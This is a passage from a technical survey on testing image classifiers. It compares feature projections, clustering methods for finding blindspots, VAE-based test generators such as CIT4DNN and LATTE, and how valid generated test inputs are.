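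The tester then compares the predictors on the remaining inputs by log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to the actual outcome. Always predicting the overall failure rate gives a log loss equal to the entropy of failure. A predictor's improvement on this baseline estimates how much information about failure it has extracted. A large gap between the feature and score predictors points to projection loss, and one between the score and cell predictors points to binning loss. Another predictor, trained on the raw inputs, could be used to estimate representation loss.

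In the invented example with two axes, the baseline log loss is 0.0148 bits. A perfect predictor using the features would reduce this to 0, but the best predictor using only the scores, or only the cell, would not improve on the baseline. With three axes and equal-count bins, the best score predictor would also reach 0, but the best cell predictor would reach only 0.0103, so the tester would know to change the bins and keep the axes.

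Accuracy would be a poor substitute for log loss because, in the example, always predicting success would be right 99.865% of the time. The test also requires many failures. A model that is wrong on 5% of inputs would produce about 500 failures in a set of 10,000, but the model in the example would produce only about 13. Failure rates for 78,125 cells can't be estimated from 10,000 inputs either, because most cells would be empty.

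A weak predictor can also hide information loss. Lause and colleagues found that cell-type prediction from nearest neighbours was about as accurate on t-SNE and UMAP plots as in the original gene data, and sometimes more so. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits the information available, not how well a given method uses it. Nearest-neighbour methods often perform poorly in many dimensions. If failure seems easier to predict from the projection than from the full features, the tester can't conclude that the projection lost nothing, and needs a better predictor for the full features.

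In a close precedent from gene research, Kaski and colleagues used self-organising maps, which assign each gene to one of a limited number of units, much as a grid assigns inputs to cells. They measured how well the unit predicted the gene's functional class, using log-likelihood, which is equivalent to log loss. For human genes, they also predicted the class from the full data point and treated that score as an approximate upper limit. The gap between the two scores measures the loss for gene classes, and a tester would want to know the same kind of loss for failures.

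None of the coverage-grid experiments described so far includes this comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone has made it. Byun and Rayadurgam took a step toward it by measuring the association between a digit's cell and its class. Repeating their calculation with failure in place of class would show how well the cell predicts failure, but measuring how much the grid had lost would also require a predictor that uses the full features.

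## Do different projections reveal different failures?

Berthier and colleagues found that swapping PCA for ICA made no difference to the coverage their test generator reached, but coverage doesn't show which failures a projection helps testers find. The best evidence on that comes from a related task, debugging image classifiers, in which researchers run a model on labelled images, project the images' features, and look for groups on which the model often fails.

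These methods start from errors that the tester has already observed. Most use a clustering algorithm, which groups nearby points without cutting the axes into bins. They do not fill a coverage grid, so they give only indirect evidence about grids. But if a projection mixes failing images with correctly classified ones, neither a clustering algorithm nor a grid will separate them well.

### t-SNE, UMAP and scvis

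PCA preserves variance, whereas the non-linear projections in these studies try to keep each input close to its original neighbours. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) first turns distances into probabilities. The probability that input i would pick input j as a neighbour is proportional to

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the x's are feature vectors. The width σᵢ is smaller where the data are dense, so every input has about the same effective number of neighbours. t-SNE then gives each input a position y on a plane, where the probability for a pair is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), and moves the points to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The divergence rises sharply when original neighbours end up far apart, but much less when unrelated inputs end up close together. For a tester this is the wrong way round, because false neighbours are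 the worse error.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each input to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then arranges the points in a few dimensions so that their graph is similar. It sets the range of the links separately around each input, so a sparse region and a crowded one can look alike in the result. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) describes this loss of density as UMAP's main limitation.

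The third method, scvis, comes from gene research. It trains an autoencoder with t-SNE's objective as part of the loss. The encoder can then place new inputs on the plane, whereas standard t-SNE only positions the inputs in its original run. A coverage grid has to place every new test, so standard t-SNE is unsuitable even if it separates failures well.

### Training models to have known blindspots

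Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's blindspots, so it is hard to tell what a search has missed. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) solved this in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* with SpotCheck, a program that generates simple images and trains models to fail on chosen groups of them.

The images show coloured shapes and text, and the model has to detect whether there is a square. Each set of images varies in six to eight features, such as the square's colour or the presence of a circle. Each model has one to three blindspots, each defined by a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a blue striped square with text on a speckled background. The researchers created each blindspot by mislabelling every training image that belonged to it. The trained models were right on about 99% of images outside their blindspots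 and on almost none inside them.

The researchers also introduced PlaneSpot, a method that searches for blindspots in a two-dimensional projection. For the test images of one class, it records the activations of the model's second-to-last layer and reduces them to two numbers with scvis. It rescales these numbers to between 0 and 1 and adds a third, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a small weight w. PlaneSpot then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the points and treats each Gaussian as a cluster. It chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit and few parameters. It lists clusters with many errors and a high error rate first.

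A cluster matches a blindspot if at least 80% of its images belong to that blindspot. The blindspot counts as found if its matching clusters together contain at least 80% of its images. Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with three earlier methods, and allowed each to return ten groups:

- Domino uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It keeps 128 PCA axes and fits a mixture of Gaussians.
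- Spotlight searches the tested model's own features, without a projection, for a Gaussian-shaped region with many errors.
- Barlow uses the features of a separate classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) describes how it selects the features most informative about the model's errors, builds a decision tree on them, and reports the branches with unusually high error rates.

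They repeated the comparison on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The models had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and typical blindspots were "zebras" and "elephants with people". Mislabelling the photographs created all the intended blindspots in only 65 of 90 models, and the researchers kept only those 65. They also lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. The table gives the average share of blindspots found, with standard errors in brackets.

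| Method | Projection | SpotCheck | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | scvis, 2 dimensions | 88% (3) | 48% (5) |
| Spotlight | none | 79% (3) | 14% (4) |
| Domino | PCA, 128 dimensions | 64% (4) | 38% (5) |
| Barlow | none | 43% (4) | 9% (3) |

PlaneSpot did best on both, although it kept the fewest dimensions. In a smaller test on photographs of birds, its lead over Domino shrank to four percentage points (61% against 57%), which is within the margin of error.

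Barlow is the closest of the four to a coverage grid, because its decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so each branch is a box, like a grid cell. Plumb and colleagues take its poor results as a sign that splitting on single features is not promising. But Barlow also used different features from the others, so the comparison doesn't establish that the boxes caused the poor results.

### Two dimensions against sixteen

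These methods differ in several ways at once. A more useful experiment for coverage grids changed only the projection in PlaneSpot. Plumb and colleagues ran it on 50 other SpotCheck models and the 65 COCO models.

| Projection | Dimensions | SpotCheck | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 2 | 70% (6.2) | 33% (4.7) |
| t-SNE | 2 | 86% (4.0) | 48% (4.8) |
| scvis | 2 | 85% (4.5) | 48% (4.7) |
| scvis | 4 | 86% (4.3) | not tested |
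| scvis | 8 | 66% (5.9) | not tested |
| scvis | 16 | 53% (6.6) | not tested |

With two dimensions, the non-linear projections found about 15 percentage points more of the blindspots than PCA. This gap appeared on both drawings and photographs. Each gap alone would be modest evidence, since it is roughly two standard errors if the results were independent. The experiments did not include PCA with more dimensions inside PlaneSpot, so five or ten PCA axes might have closed the gap.

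The fall from 85% to 53% as scvis kept more dimensions is larger and clearer. More dimensions can carry more information about an image, but the clustering algorithm has to be able to use it, and Plumb and colleagues point out that clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions.

PlaneSpot's design suggests a more specific explanation. With two projected dimensions plus confidence, a Gaussian of unrestricted shape has nine parameters, three for its centre and six for its spread. With sixteen dimensions plus confidence, it has 170. The information criterion penalises every parameter, so an extra cluster must improve the fit much more with sixteen dimensions than with two, and two blindspots may end up in one large cluster. Confidence is also only one of 17 coordinates instead of one of three, so it may have less influence on the clusters. The researchers did not test these explanations.

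Neither would apply directly to a grid. Extra axes may leave a mixture of Gaussians with too few clusters, but they give a grid too many cells for the available tests.

### Where the merged blindspots were lost

PlaneSpot's most common error was merging blindspots. On average, 57% of the images in a missed blindspot were in clusters that combined several blindspots. The projection may have placed these blindspots on top of each other, or the clustering may have joined groups that the projection had kept apart.

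The researchers looked at the scvis plots of the ten models where merging accounted for at least half of the missed images. In eight of them, the blindspots were easy to tell apart by eye, so the clustering had lost information that the projection kept.

Two blindspots can share a grid cell because of binning loss or projection loss. If one lies around 0.15 on an axis and the other around 0.25, the loss comes from binning, and a boundary at 0.2 separates them. If both lie around 0.2, the loss comes from the projection, and the tester needs another axis.

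The eight cases are encouraging for two-dimensional projections, but the researchers already knew which images belonged to which blindspot. A tester looking at the same plot without that knowledge might not see where one group ends and the next begins.

Plots for ordinary models, whose blindspots nobody had created on purpose, also showed many blindspots reported in earlier work, such as men with blond hair in a model that detects blond hair. Frisbees without people or dogs appeared as scattered outliers, which a clustering algorithm could easily miss. A reported weakness on tiger cats did not show up.

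On the plot, the low-confidence images of tench, a freshwater fish, mostly showed the fish underwater. This suggested a correction to earlier work, which had reported that a classifier relied on people holding the fish. The researchers collected new photographs and found that the model recognised all 40 fish held by people, 39 of 40 in nets, and 35 of 40 underwater.

### What the confidence axis adds

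The choice of projection mattered less than the third coordinate, confidence. On the 20 models used for tuning, PlaneSpot found 57% of blindspots with the weight w set to 0, which removes confidence. Even a small weight of 0.025 raised this to 95%, a gain of 38 points and more than twice the gap between PCA and scvis. With a weight of 0.05 or 0.1, it found 87–88%.

Confidence helps the clustering algorithm separate the images the model gets wrong from those it gets right. PlaneSpot uses confidence in the correct class, which is close to zero for the images in a blindspot. A tester who builds a coverage grid before labelling the tests doesn't know the correct class and has only the model's confidence in its own answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. So 57% is probably a better guide than 95% for a grid whose axes come from features alone.

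### What the methods tended to miss

All four methods were less likely to find a blindspot if its definition included whether the square was above or below the middle of the image. Image classifiers usually learn to recognise an object wherever it appears, so their features may carry little information about position. A VAE might do better, because Burgess and colleagues found that position was the first feature their model encoded on dSprites when its capacity was limited. A grid built from VAE features could therefore reveal a weakness in the upper half of the image that a grid built from classifier features misses, even though the VAE grid omits the difference between a heart and a square. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of projection on such a blindspot.

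Every method also found a smaller share of the blindspots when a model had three than when it had one, so tests with a single blindspot make a method look better than it is. Narrowly defined blindspots were harder to find for every method except Spotlight.

Even two settings of the same method can reveal different failures. In tuning, Spotlight found an average of 88% of blindspots with either of two minimum group sizes. But the settings differed considerably in how well they found broad and narrow blindspots, which the average alone doesn't show.

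How Plumb and colleagues created the blindspots limits all these results. When they flipped each label in a blindspot with 50% probability instead of mislabelling every image, the models learned the intended blindspots in 36 of 50 cases. At 30%, the models learned them in only five. Leaving the images out of training, which is closer to how a blindspot might arise in practice, never produced the intended blindspots.

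Full mislabelling trains the network to answer "no square" for blue striped squares on speckled backgrounds and "square" for the rest. To do this, the network has to learn to recognise exactly the mislabelled images, so its features must separate them. A real blindspot may exist because the network has not learned the relevant difference, as when a digit classifier gives an odd 4 the same activations as a 9. The researchers acknowledge that blindspots created by mislabelling may differ from natural ones. If they differ in this way, the experiments probably make projections of a model's own features look better than they are.

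### The model's own features or an outside encoder's?

Plumb and colleagues tested the choice of features by giving Domino the tested model's activations instead of CLIP's features. Domino then found 80% of SpotCheck blindspots, up from 64%. Spotlight, which also uses the model's activations, found about the same share. On COCO, however, Domino with CLIP's features found 38% and Spotlight only 14%. The researchers suggest that CLIP works better on COCO because it learned from photographs. This is plausible, but they report the swap only for SpotCheck's synthetic images, and PlaneSpot had the best score on COCO using the model's own features.

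Attaoui and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied six networks for use in cars, including ones that detect a driver's gaze, an unattended child and the correct steering angle. Their methods group only the images on which a network fails, so an engineer can inspect each group and identify the fault that caused the failures.

They tried 99 combinations of features, projection and clustering. Some features came from four outside networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. They used these networks with or without further training on the car images. Other features came from an autoencoder, or from heatmaps that show how much each pixel or neuron of the tested network contributed to its output. For each kind of feature, they used no projection, PCA with ten dimensions or UMAP with two, then one of three clustering algorithms.

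The researchers took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed, so they knew the cause of each failure. Depending on the network, they added blur, noise, darkness, sunglasses or a hand over the face, among other changes. They measured each group's purity, which is the share of its images that had the group's most common alteration. Median purity was 80% for the outside networks used without further training and 65% for the autoencoder and heatmaps.

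They explain the heatmap results by noting that blur or darkness affects the whole image, while a heatmap records which parts influenced the output. Two blurred faces with shadows in different places may therefore have very different heatmaps. The autoencoder was trained only on unaltered images, so it may have ignored the alterations. A VAE trained on clean images could also ignore them when used to build a coverage grid. Training the outside networks further gave worse results, with a median purity of 40% or less, probably because the training images did not include the alterations.

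The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. One used heatmaps and the other used activations. Their networks also differed: SpotCheck's had learned to single out the images in their blindspots, while the car networks had never seen the alterations that caused their failures.

When Attaoui and colleagues examined failures already present in three of the networks, such as a gaze on the border between two directions, the tested network's heatmaps did better. With UMAP and a suitable clustering algorithm, they gave the purest groups, at 92%. The best combination with an outside network used PCA and reached 90%. An outside encoder thus seems safer for conditions the tested network never learned about, though the network's own features may be about as good for distinctions it did learn.

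Outside encoders are now the usual choice, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes. However, the largest object in a picture tends to dominate their features. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract the average CLIP vector of each class before projecting, so that the remaining features reflect the surroundings more than the object. On photographs of dogs, their method could pick out effects they had added, such as snow or motion blur. On military vehicles, it grouped images by surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) objects more generally that it is often unclear which concept unites the images in such a group.

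### UMAP's advantage depends on the next step

Attaoui and colleagues also measured how many of the alterations each combination revealed. An alteration counted as revealed if at least 90% of the images in some group had it. When the features came from the outside networks without further training, the median share revealed was 85% for combinations with UMAP and 55% for those with PCA or no projection, even though PCA kept ten dimensions and UMAP only two.

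The results for individual combinations are more mixed. The table covers the three networks for which the researchers could also identify natural causes of failure. VGG-16 is one of the outside networks. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, while DBSCAN forms clusters from dense regions of any shape.

| Features and clustering | Projection | Added causes found | Natural causes found |
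|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, DBSCAN | none | 58% | 62% |
| VGG-16, DBSCAN | UMAP | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16, k-means | none | 79% | 51% |
| VGG-16, k-means | PCA | 54% | 47% |
| VGG-16, k-means | UMAP | 100% | 51% |
| Heatmaps, DBSCAN | PCA | 25% | 86% |
| Heatmaps, DBSCAN | UMAP | 96% | 91% |

When UMAP replaced PCA on the heatmaps, the share of causes found rose by 71 percentage points for added causes but only five for natural ones. With VGG-16 and k-means, UMAP was no better than no projection on natural causes. The results for added and natural causes aren't directly comparable, because a natural cause only had to be the most common one in some group to count as found. This rule favours methods that produce many groups. Across all six networks, VGG-16 features with UMAP produced 174 groups for the added causes when clustered with DBSCAN and 24 with k-means.

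Rare causes showed a similar pattern. Among causes behind less than 18% of the failures, VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN found 85%. With k-means instead of DBSCAN, it found 46%, slightly less than the 51% it found without projection. None of the combinations did well on causes behind less than 5% of the failures.

A coverage grid resembles k-means more than DBSCAN in that its boundaries don't follow the shape of the groups. UMAP tends to gather similar images into compact clumps, and DBSCAN can trace the edge of each one, but a grid bin may split a clump or contain several. UMAP's advantage in these experiments may therefore not carry over to grids.

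Many researchers choose UMAP without testing it on failures. *VISLIX* (2025) and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) both use it because earlier studies found that it helps clustering. Alblas and colleagues compared it with t-SNE, PCA, kernel PCA and a sparse autoencoder, and chose UMAP with ten dimensions because that combination had the highest silhouette score. This score measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to other clusters, but the images in a compact, well-separated cluster may still fail for different reasons.

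### Letting a neural network choose the projection

De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) try to automate the choice of projection and clustering in *TOPOMAP*. TopoMap runs many combinations of the two on the same inputs, without using the tested model. For each combination, it trains a new neural network to predict an input's cluster from the original image, sound or text. It then measures how accurately this network distinguishes each pair of clusters, and keeps the combination with the highest accuracy on its worst pair. The idea is that if a network can tell the clusters apart, they differ in some recognisable way.

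The researchers applied TopoMap to six datasets. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is closely related to PCA. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a linear projection that uses labels to separate the classes, and BIRCH is a hierarchical clustering algorithm.

| Data | Chosen projection | Clustering | Clusters | Accuracy on worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | SVD | k-means | 90 | 94% |
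| CIFAR-10 photographs | PCA | k-means | 40 | 92% |
| Speech recordings | t-SNE | k-means | 40 | 44% |
| News articles | PCA | BIRCH | 138 | 68% |
| Udacity driving images | t-SNE | BIRCH | 9 | 99% |
| Synthetic eye images | LDA | k-means | 27 | 92% |

No projection performed best in every case. Linear projections performed best four times and UMAP never did, in contrast to the studies that favoured non-linear projections. The silhouette score and two other standard measures of clustering quality did not consistently match TopoMap's choices.

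TopoMap's criterion also doesn't account for failures. On CIFAR-10, PCA grouped pictures of horses by whether the background was dark, white or an open sky. A neural network can easily tell these groups apart, but the differences may be unrelated to the tested model's errors. People didn't always see the same distinctions. When volunteers sorted images between pairs of clusters, their accuracy correlated with the network's at 0.74 for MNIST but only 0.35 for CIFAR-10, which was not statistically significant.

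De Vita and colleagues tested whether the clusters were related to faults by using mutants, which are copies of a model with a deliberate fault such as wrong training labels or a poor learning rate. They retrained each original model and each mutant 20 times. A set of tests exposes a mutant if the mutant's performance on it differs clearly from the original's. The researchers ranked the clusters by their share of inputs that the mutant got wrong more often than the original did, and added clusters to a test set in that order until the set exposed the mutant.

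On average, exposing the mutant with TopoMap took about 9% of the test inputs. Random sets of the same size exposed it 65% of the time. TopoMap's success rate was 100%, but only because the researchers kept adding clusters until they succeeded. A tester looking for an unknown fault could not rank the clusters this way. The ranking also gives TopoMap an advantage unrelated to its projection. If someone divided the inputs into small groups at random, some groups would contain more useful inputs by luck, and ranking would put those first. The comparison with random selection doesn't control for this.

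The benefit also varied widely. Random sets exposed the mutant 42% of the time for MNIST but 99% of the time for the eye images, where there was almost no room for improvement. On MNIST, the researchers also tried DeepGini, which picks the inputs on which the tested model is least certain. Of the inputs it selected, 45% were useful, compared with 25% of those in TopoMap's clusters, even though DeepGini had no information about which inputs would expose the mutants.

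De Vita and colleagues also compared TopoMap on MNIST with an actual grid, DeepHyperion, which divides digits into cells along hand-designed axes such as brightness and slant. They split both maps by digit into a similar number of regions. In the top-ranked regions, 96% of TopoMap's inputs were useful, compared with 88% of DeepHyperion's. But these selections averaged only about three of the 10,000 test images for TopoMap and five for DeepHyperion, and the researchers again ranked the regions using the known results.

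A further test, which did not depend on that ranking, measured how well each map separated misclassified images from the rest for six digit classifiers. It used Gini impurity, which is 2m(1 − m) for a region with error rate m, so it is zero if the classifier gets everything in the region right or everything wrong. The better map depended on the classifier, even for the same images: TopoMap had the lower average impurity for three classifiers and DeepHyperion for the other three. On the small network LeNet5, for instance, TopoMap scored 0.131 and DeepHyperion 0.192, while on the larger VGG11 they scored 0.102 and 0.066.

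## What does an empty cell mean, and can a test be made for it?

Testers look for empty cells so they can add tests there, but whether they can fill a cell depends on why it is empty.

A cell may be empty because the tester hasn't included an input of that kind, even though such inputs exist. In other cases, the combination of features that the cell represents can't occur. If one axis tracked the thickness of a digit's strokes and another the total amount of ink, the cell for very thin strokes and a lot of ink would stay empty however many digits the tester collected. Some empty cells are by-products of the projection. An encoder may place the 0s and the 1s in separate clusters, and the cells between the clusters may not correspond to any kind of digit.

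The 6,561-cell grid that Byun and Rayadurgam built probably had a mixture of these. The MNIST training images left 11.2% of it empty and the 280,000 EMNIST digits left 16.4%, so the training images reached at least about 340 cells that EMNIST missed. Real digits exist for those cells, so they are gaps in the EMNIST suite, even though that suite was almost five times as large as the training set. We can't tell from the scores why both collections left some of the same cells empty.

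More data can show that digits belonging in an empty cell are rare, but not that they are impossible. If none of 60,000 images lands in a cell that the tester picked in advance, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one input in 20,000 belongs there. Berthier and colleagues interpret a zero in their conditional tables as a missing training example, which assumes that such an example could exist.

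### Holes in the latent space

A VAE's training pulls the codes of all inputs towards a standard Gaussian, but the match is usually imperfect. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the mismatch using the aggregate posterior, which is the average of the bell curves that the encoder assigns to the training inputs. The latent space has a hole wherever the standard Gaussian has high density and the aggregate posterior has low density.

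*D2C* (2021) defines a hole as a region that contains a large share δ of the Gaussian's probability but only a small share ε of the encoded data. It also proves that a VAE can have large holes even when the divergence between the two distributions is small. The proof divides the Gaussian into regions of equal probability, much like the cells of a coverage grid, and puts data in only half of them. In the simplest version, the data have twice the Gaussian's density in the occupied half, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. That is much less than the 3.8 that one off-centre latent variable added to the loss in an earlier example, so half the cells could be permanently empty with little effect on training.

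The decoder is unreliable in these regions. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) notes that training almost never reaches them, and *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors* (2020) notes that points there don't decode to anything resembling the data. A Two-Stage VAE reduces the mismatch. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, avoid it by construction. But a standard diffusion model has as many latent variables as the image has pixels, so it doesn't supply the few axes a grid needs.

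### One cell, many inputs

A cell doesn't specify a single input, even when valid inputs exist for it. When a layer of 42 neurons is reduced to two PCA axes, the feature vectors that share a given pair of scores fill a 40-dimensional space, and each cell covers a range of pairs. Several images may also have the same feature vector.

The usual way to convert PCA scores back to a feature vector is to set every dropped direction to its average. This can give values the layer can't produce. In the earlier two-neuron layer, both neurons average 10, and axis 1 has weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose the values are ReLU outputs, which can't be negative. A score of −13 converts back to an impossible −0.4 for neuron A. But values of 0 for A and 1.67 for B also give a score of −13, so the tester shouldn't rule out the cell yet. No pair of non-negative values scores below −14, so a cell at −20 can never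 be filled.

Passing this check is not enough, because the earlier layers may be unable to produce 0 and 1.67 together from any image, or may produce them only from images that look like noise.

### Solving for an image

Berthier and colleagues avoid reversing the projection by searching for the image itself. Their tool starts with 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified test images and repeats these steps:

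1. Choose an interval that the suite rarely or never reaches.
2. Pick an existing test whose score is close to that interval.
3. Express the target interval, and the network up to the layer in question, as linear constraints.
4. Find the image that satisfies the constraints with the smallest change from the chosen test, measured by the pixel that changes most.
5. Keep the new image if it is close enough to the original to count as realistic. If the network labels the two differently, record an adversarial example.

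The researchers made 360 runs of up to 100 steps, using PCA in some and ICA in others. Between 10% and 60% of the steps produced a new test. Coverage rose in jumps with long plateaus between them, and PCA and ICA produced similar numbers of tests and similar coverage. Larger starting suites helped because they gave the tool more images to work from.

The solver's answer should have landed in the chosen interval, but when the real network processed the new image, the score often fell outside it, sometimes further from it than the original image's score. The tool kept many of these images anyway, because rejecting them soon left it without useful starting points.

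Berthier and colleagues attribute the misses partly to the projection and partly to their linear approximation of layers such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values. The approximated layers seem the more likely cause, because a linear projection translates exactly into the solver's constraints and so can't make a solution miss by itself. But their constraints for ReLU require only that the output be at least 0 and at least as large as the input, so the solver may use an output of 5 where the real network computes 0.

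They also tried holding the layer's other features at their original values. This brought the images closer to their targets overall, but it made little difference in a network with max-pooling.

Most of the adversarial examples appeared within the first 30 to 40 steps, and most came from runs with open-ended intervals. From the second result, the researchers conclude that aiming at intervals no training input reaches is a suitable way to find corner cases. But solutions often missed their target intervals, so some of these examples may not have landed in an empty one.

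### Decoding random points

With a VAE, a tester can choose a point in the empty cell and decode it, but the resulting image has no label. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) solves this with a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder both receive the class as an extra input. The tester gives the decoder a latent point and the class "4", and gets an image that should show a 4.

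Byun and Rayadurgam used this method on a digit classifier with 99.15% accuracy. They decoded random points from a 32-dimensional latent space until the classifier had disagreed with the requested label 1,000 times, which took 300,256 digits and about six minutes. Inspecting those 1,000 images by hand took another 28 minutes and confirmed 663 as valid failures. The rest either were too confusing even for people or did not show the requested digit.

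A third of the apparent failures were therefore not classifier errors. The valid failures make up 0.22% of the generated digits, compared with an error rate of 0.85% on real validation images. Random decoding produced easier tests than real data did, although it needed no data collection and little labelling. The experiment also used a different VAE from the eight-dimensional one used for the coverage grid, so it didn't test whether decoding can fill that grid's empty cells.

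Byun and colleagues also propose searching for latent points on which the classifier is uncertain. To keep the images plausible, the search rewards points near the centre of the Gaussian. With two latent variables, the density at (1, 1) is about 3,000 times the density at (3, 3), so the search is poorly suited to filling rare cells far from the centre.

### How CIT4DNN fills a grid

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, present CIT4DNN, which chooses latent points systematically:

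1. Train a VAE and build the axes and bins as in Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), with 20 bins per axis in most of the experiments.
2. Choose a region by distance from the centre. A shell containing 99% of the probability gives ordinary inputs. For rare ones, the tool uses two thin shells outside the main 99.99% of the probability but within 99.9999%, one close to the centre and one far from it.
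3. Build a covering array, a list of rows that each name one bin per axis. Together, the rows include every three-way combination of bins that is possible in the region.
4. Pick a random point in the box that each row describes. If the point lies outside the region, use a constraint solver to find one that lies in both.
5. Decode the points into images.

In a two-axis example, a row combines the bin from −0.67 to 0 with the bin above 0.67, and the shell lies between 2.90 and 3.26 from the centre. Most of the box formed by these bins is too close to the centre to lie in the shell, so the solver moves the point to (−0.2, 3).

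The MNIST VAE had nine useful axes, which allow up to 672,000 three-way combinations. CIT4DNN covered every combination possible in the ordinary region with about 14,700 tests. Reordering the covering array's columns produces another suite with almost no extra computation, and one array works for any VAE with the same number of axes.

Random sampling also reached full coverage of the ordinary region, but needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many tests as CIT4DNN. In the rare region it did much worse. For MNIST it drew 1.5 billion points in an hour, but only 158,000 of them lay in the region, and they covered 88% of the combinations. CIT4DNN covered all the combinations with about 16,000 tests in 74 seconds.

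Another experiment compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD, which repeatedly alters a latent code using feedback from the classifier. SINVAD ran for five hours and CIT4DNN for less than 15 minutes. In the ordinary region, SINVAD found more MNIST failures (842 against 671), but CIT4DNN found 1,339 when it used two column orders. In the rare region, CIT4DNN found more than 50 times as many failures as SINVAD did.

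Comparing coverage favours CIT4DNN because it is built to reach full coverage. A more independent comparison used DeepHyperion's hand-designed axes. On these axes, CIT4DNN's ordinary and rare tests together filled more cells than the tests from DeepHyperion-CS, an improved version of DeepHyperion, and took under two minutes instead of an hour.

CIT4DNN's 100% coverage is measured on latent points. Like IDC, the method rules out boxes only by their distance from the centre, so it also decodes points that lie in holes. The decoded image may not belong to the intended cell, because the encoder could map it elsewhere.

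### Disagreement is not always failure

CIT4DNN counts a failure whenever two classifiers trained for the same task give different labels. On a correctly labeled real test image, they can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so the sum of their error rates is an upper limit on how often they disagree on such images. The table compares this limit with the results for generated images. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

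| Images | Highest possible disagreement on real test images | Disagreement in ordinary region | Disagreement in rare region |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 18.6% | 24.6% |

Even in the ordinary region, the classifiers disagreed on generated images at about twice the maximum rate possible on real test images. The generated images may be harder, or many may have no clear label. This VAE does not receive the class as an input, so a point between the 4s and the 9s can decode to a shape halfway between the two. If people can't label the image either, the disagreement isn't evidence of a failure.

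The same doubt applies to the higher rates in the rare region. Dola and colleagues conclude that failures become more common as inputs become rarer, but they also expect points too far out to stop resembling the training data.

The rate stayed at 6.0% for the Udacity driving images, where the VAE was also the least realistic. The researchers measured realism as the share of real test images that had an image sampled from the decoder near them in the feature space of an outside network. That share was 90% for pictures of an airport runway but only 27% for the driving images. A suite can therefore cover every latent combination and still contain nothing similar to most real driving images.

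### Starting from a real image

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a method that keeps closer to real data. LATTE encodes a real image and moves its code three-tenths of the way towards the code of an anchor, an image from another class. It then replaces each part of the resulting code with the nearest entry from a list learned in training, which discourages implausible images, and decodes the result.

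With 10,000 MNIST tests, LATTE produced 2,756 disagreements between two classifiers, compared with 718 for CIT4DNN and 264 for SINVAD. On MNIST, the tests' drift from their originals, measured with an outside network's features, averaged 0.11 three-tenths of the way to the anchor and about 0.29 at halfway. Disagreements also rose with distance, and past halfway the images increasingly resembled the anchor.

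An image of a 4 that has been moved towards a 9 may now show a 9, in which case a changed prediction would be correct. Duan and colleagues do not treat such changes as definite errors, but they report no human check of the images. LATTE also isn't designed to fill empty cells. Tests that stay close to real images will often land in cells that real images already occupy.

### How many generated tests are valid?

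Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. It needn't look realistic, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may still be recognisable. They assessed five generators on three classification tasks, using 220 people and two automated validators. The validators classified 84% of the images as valid and matched the human judgements 78% of the time. Some valid images no longer had their expected label, so testers have to check the label separately.

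Both validators rely on autoencoders, which usually reconstruct unfamiliar images less accurately. This may be a weak check on images that a similar autoencoder generated, because the validator might reconstruct the blur such a model produces quite well. Guo and colleagues describe two other checks, the average pixel distance from the original and manual inspection. Only the second can be used on an image decoded from an empty cell, because that image has no original.

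Invalid images affect the coverage score as well as the failure count. Dola (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, found that three test generators produced many invalid inputs, which inflated coverage. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), people judge whether an image keeps its label, how realistic it looks and how ambiguous it is, since an image can do well on one measure and badly on another.

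A generator can produce more valid images if it stays closer to the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this with StyleGAN2, an image generator without an encoder. They replaced each latent code w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

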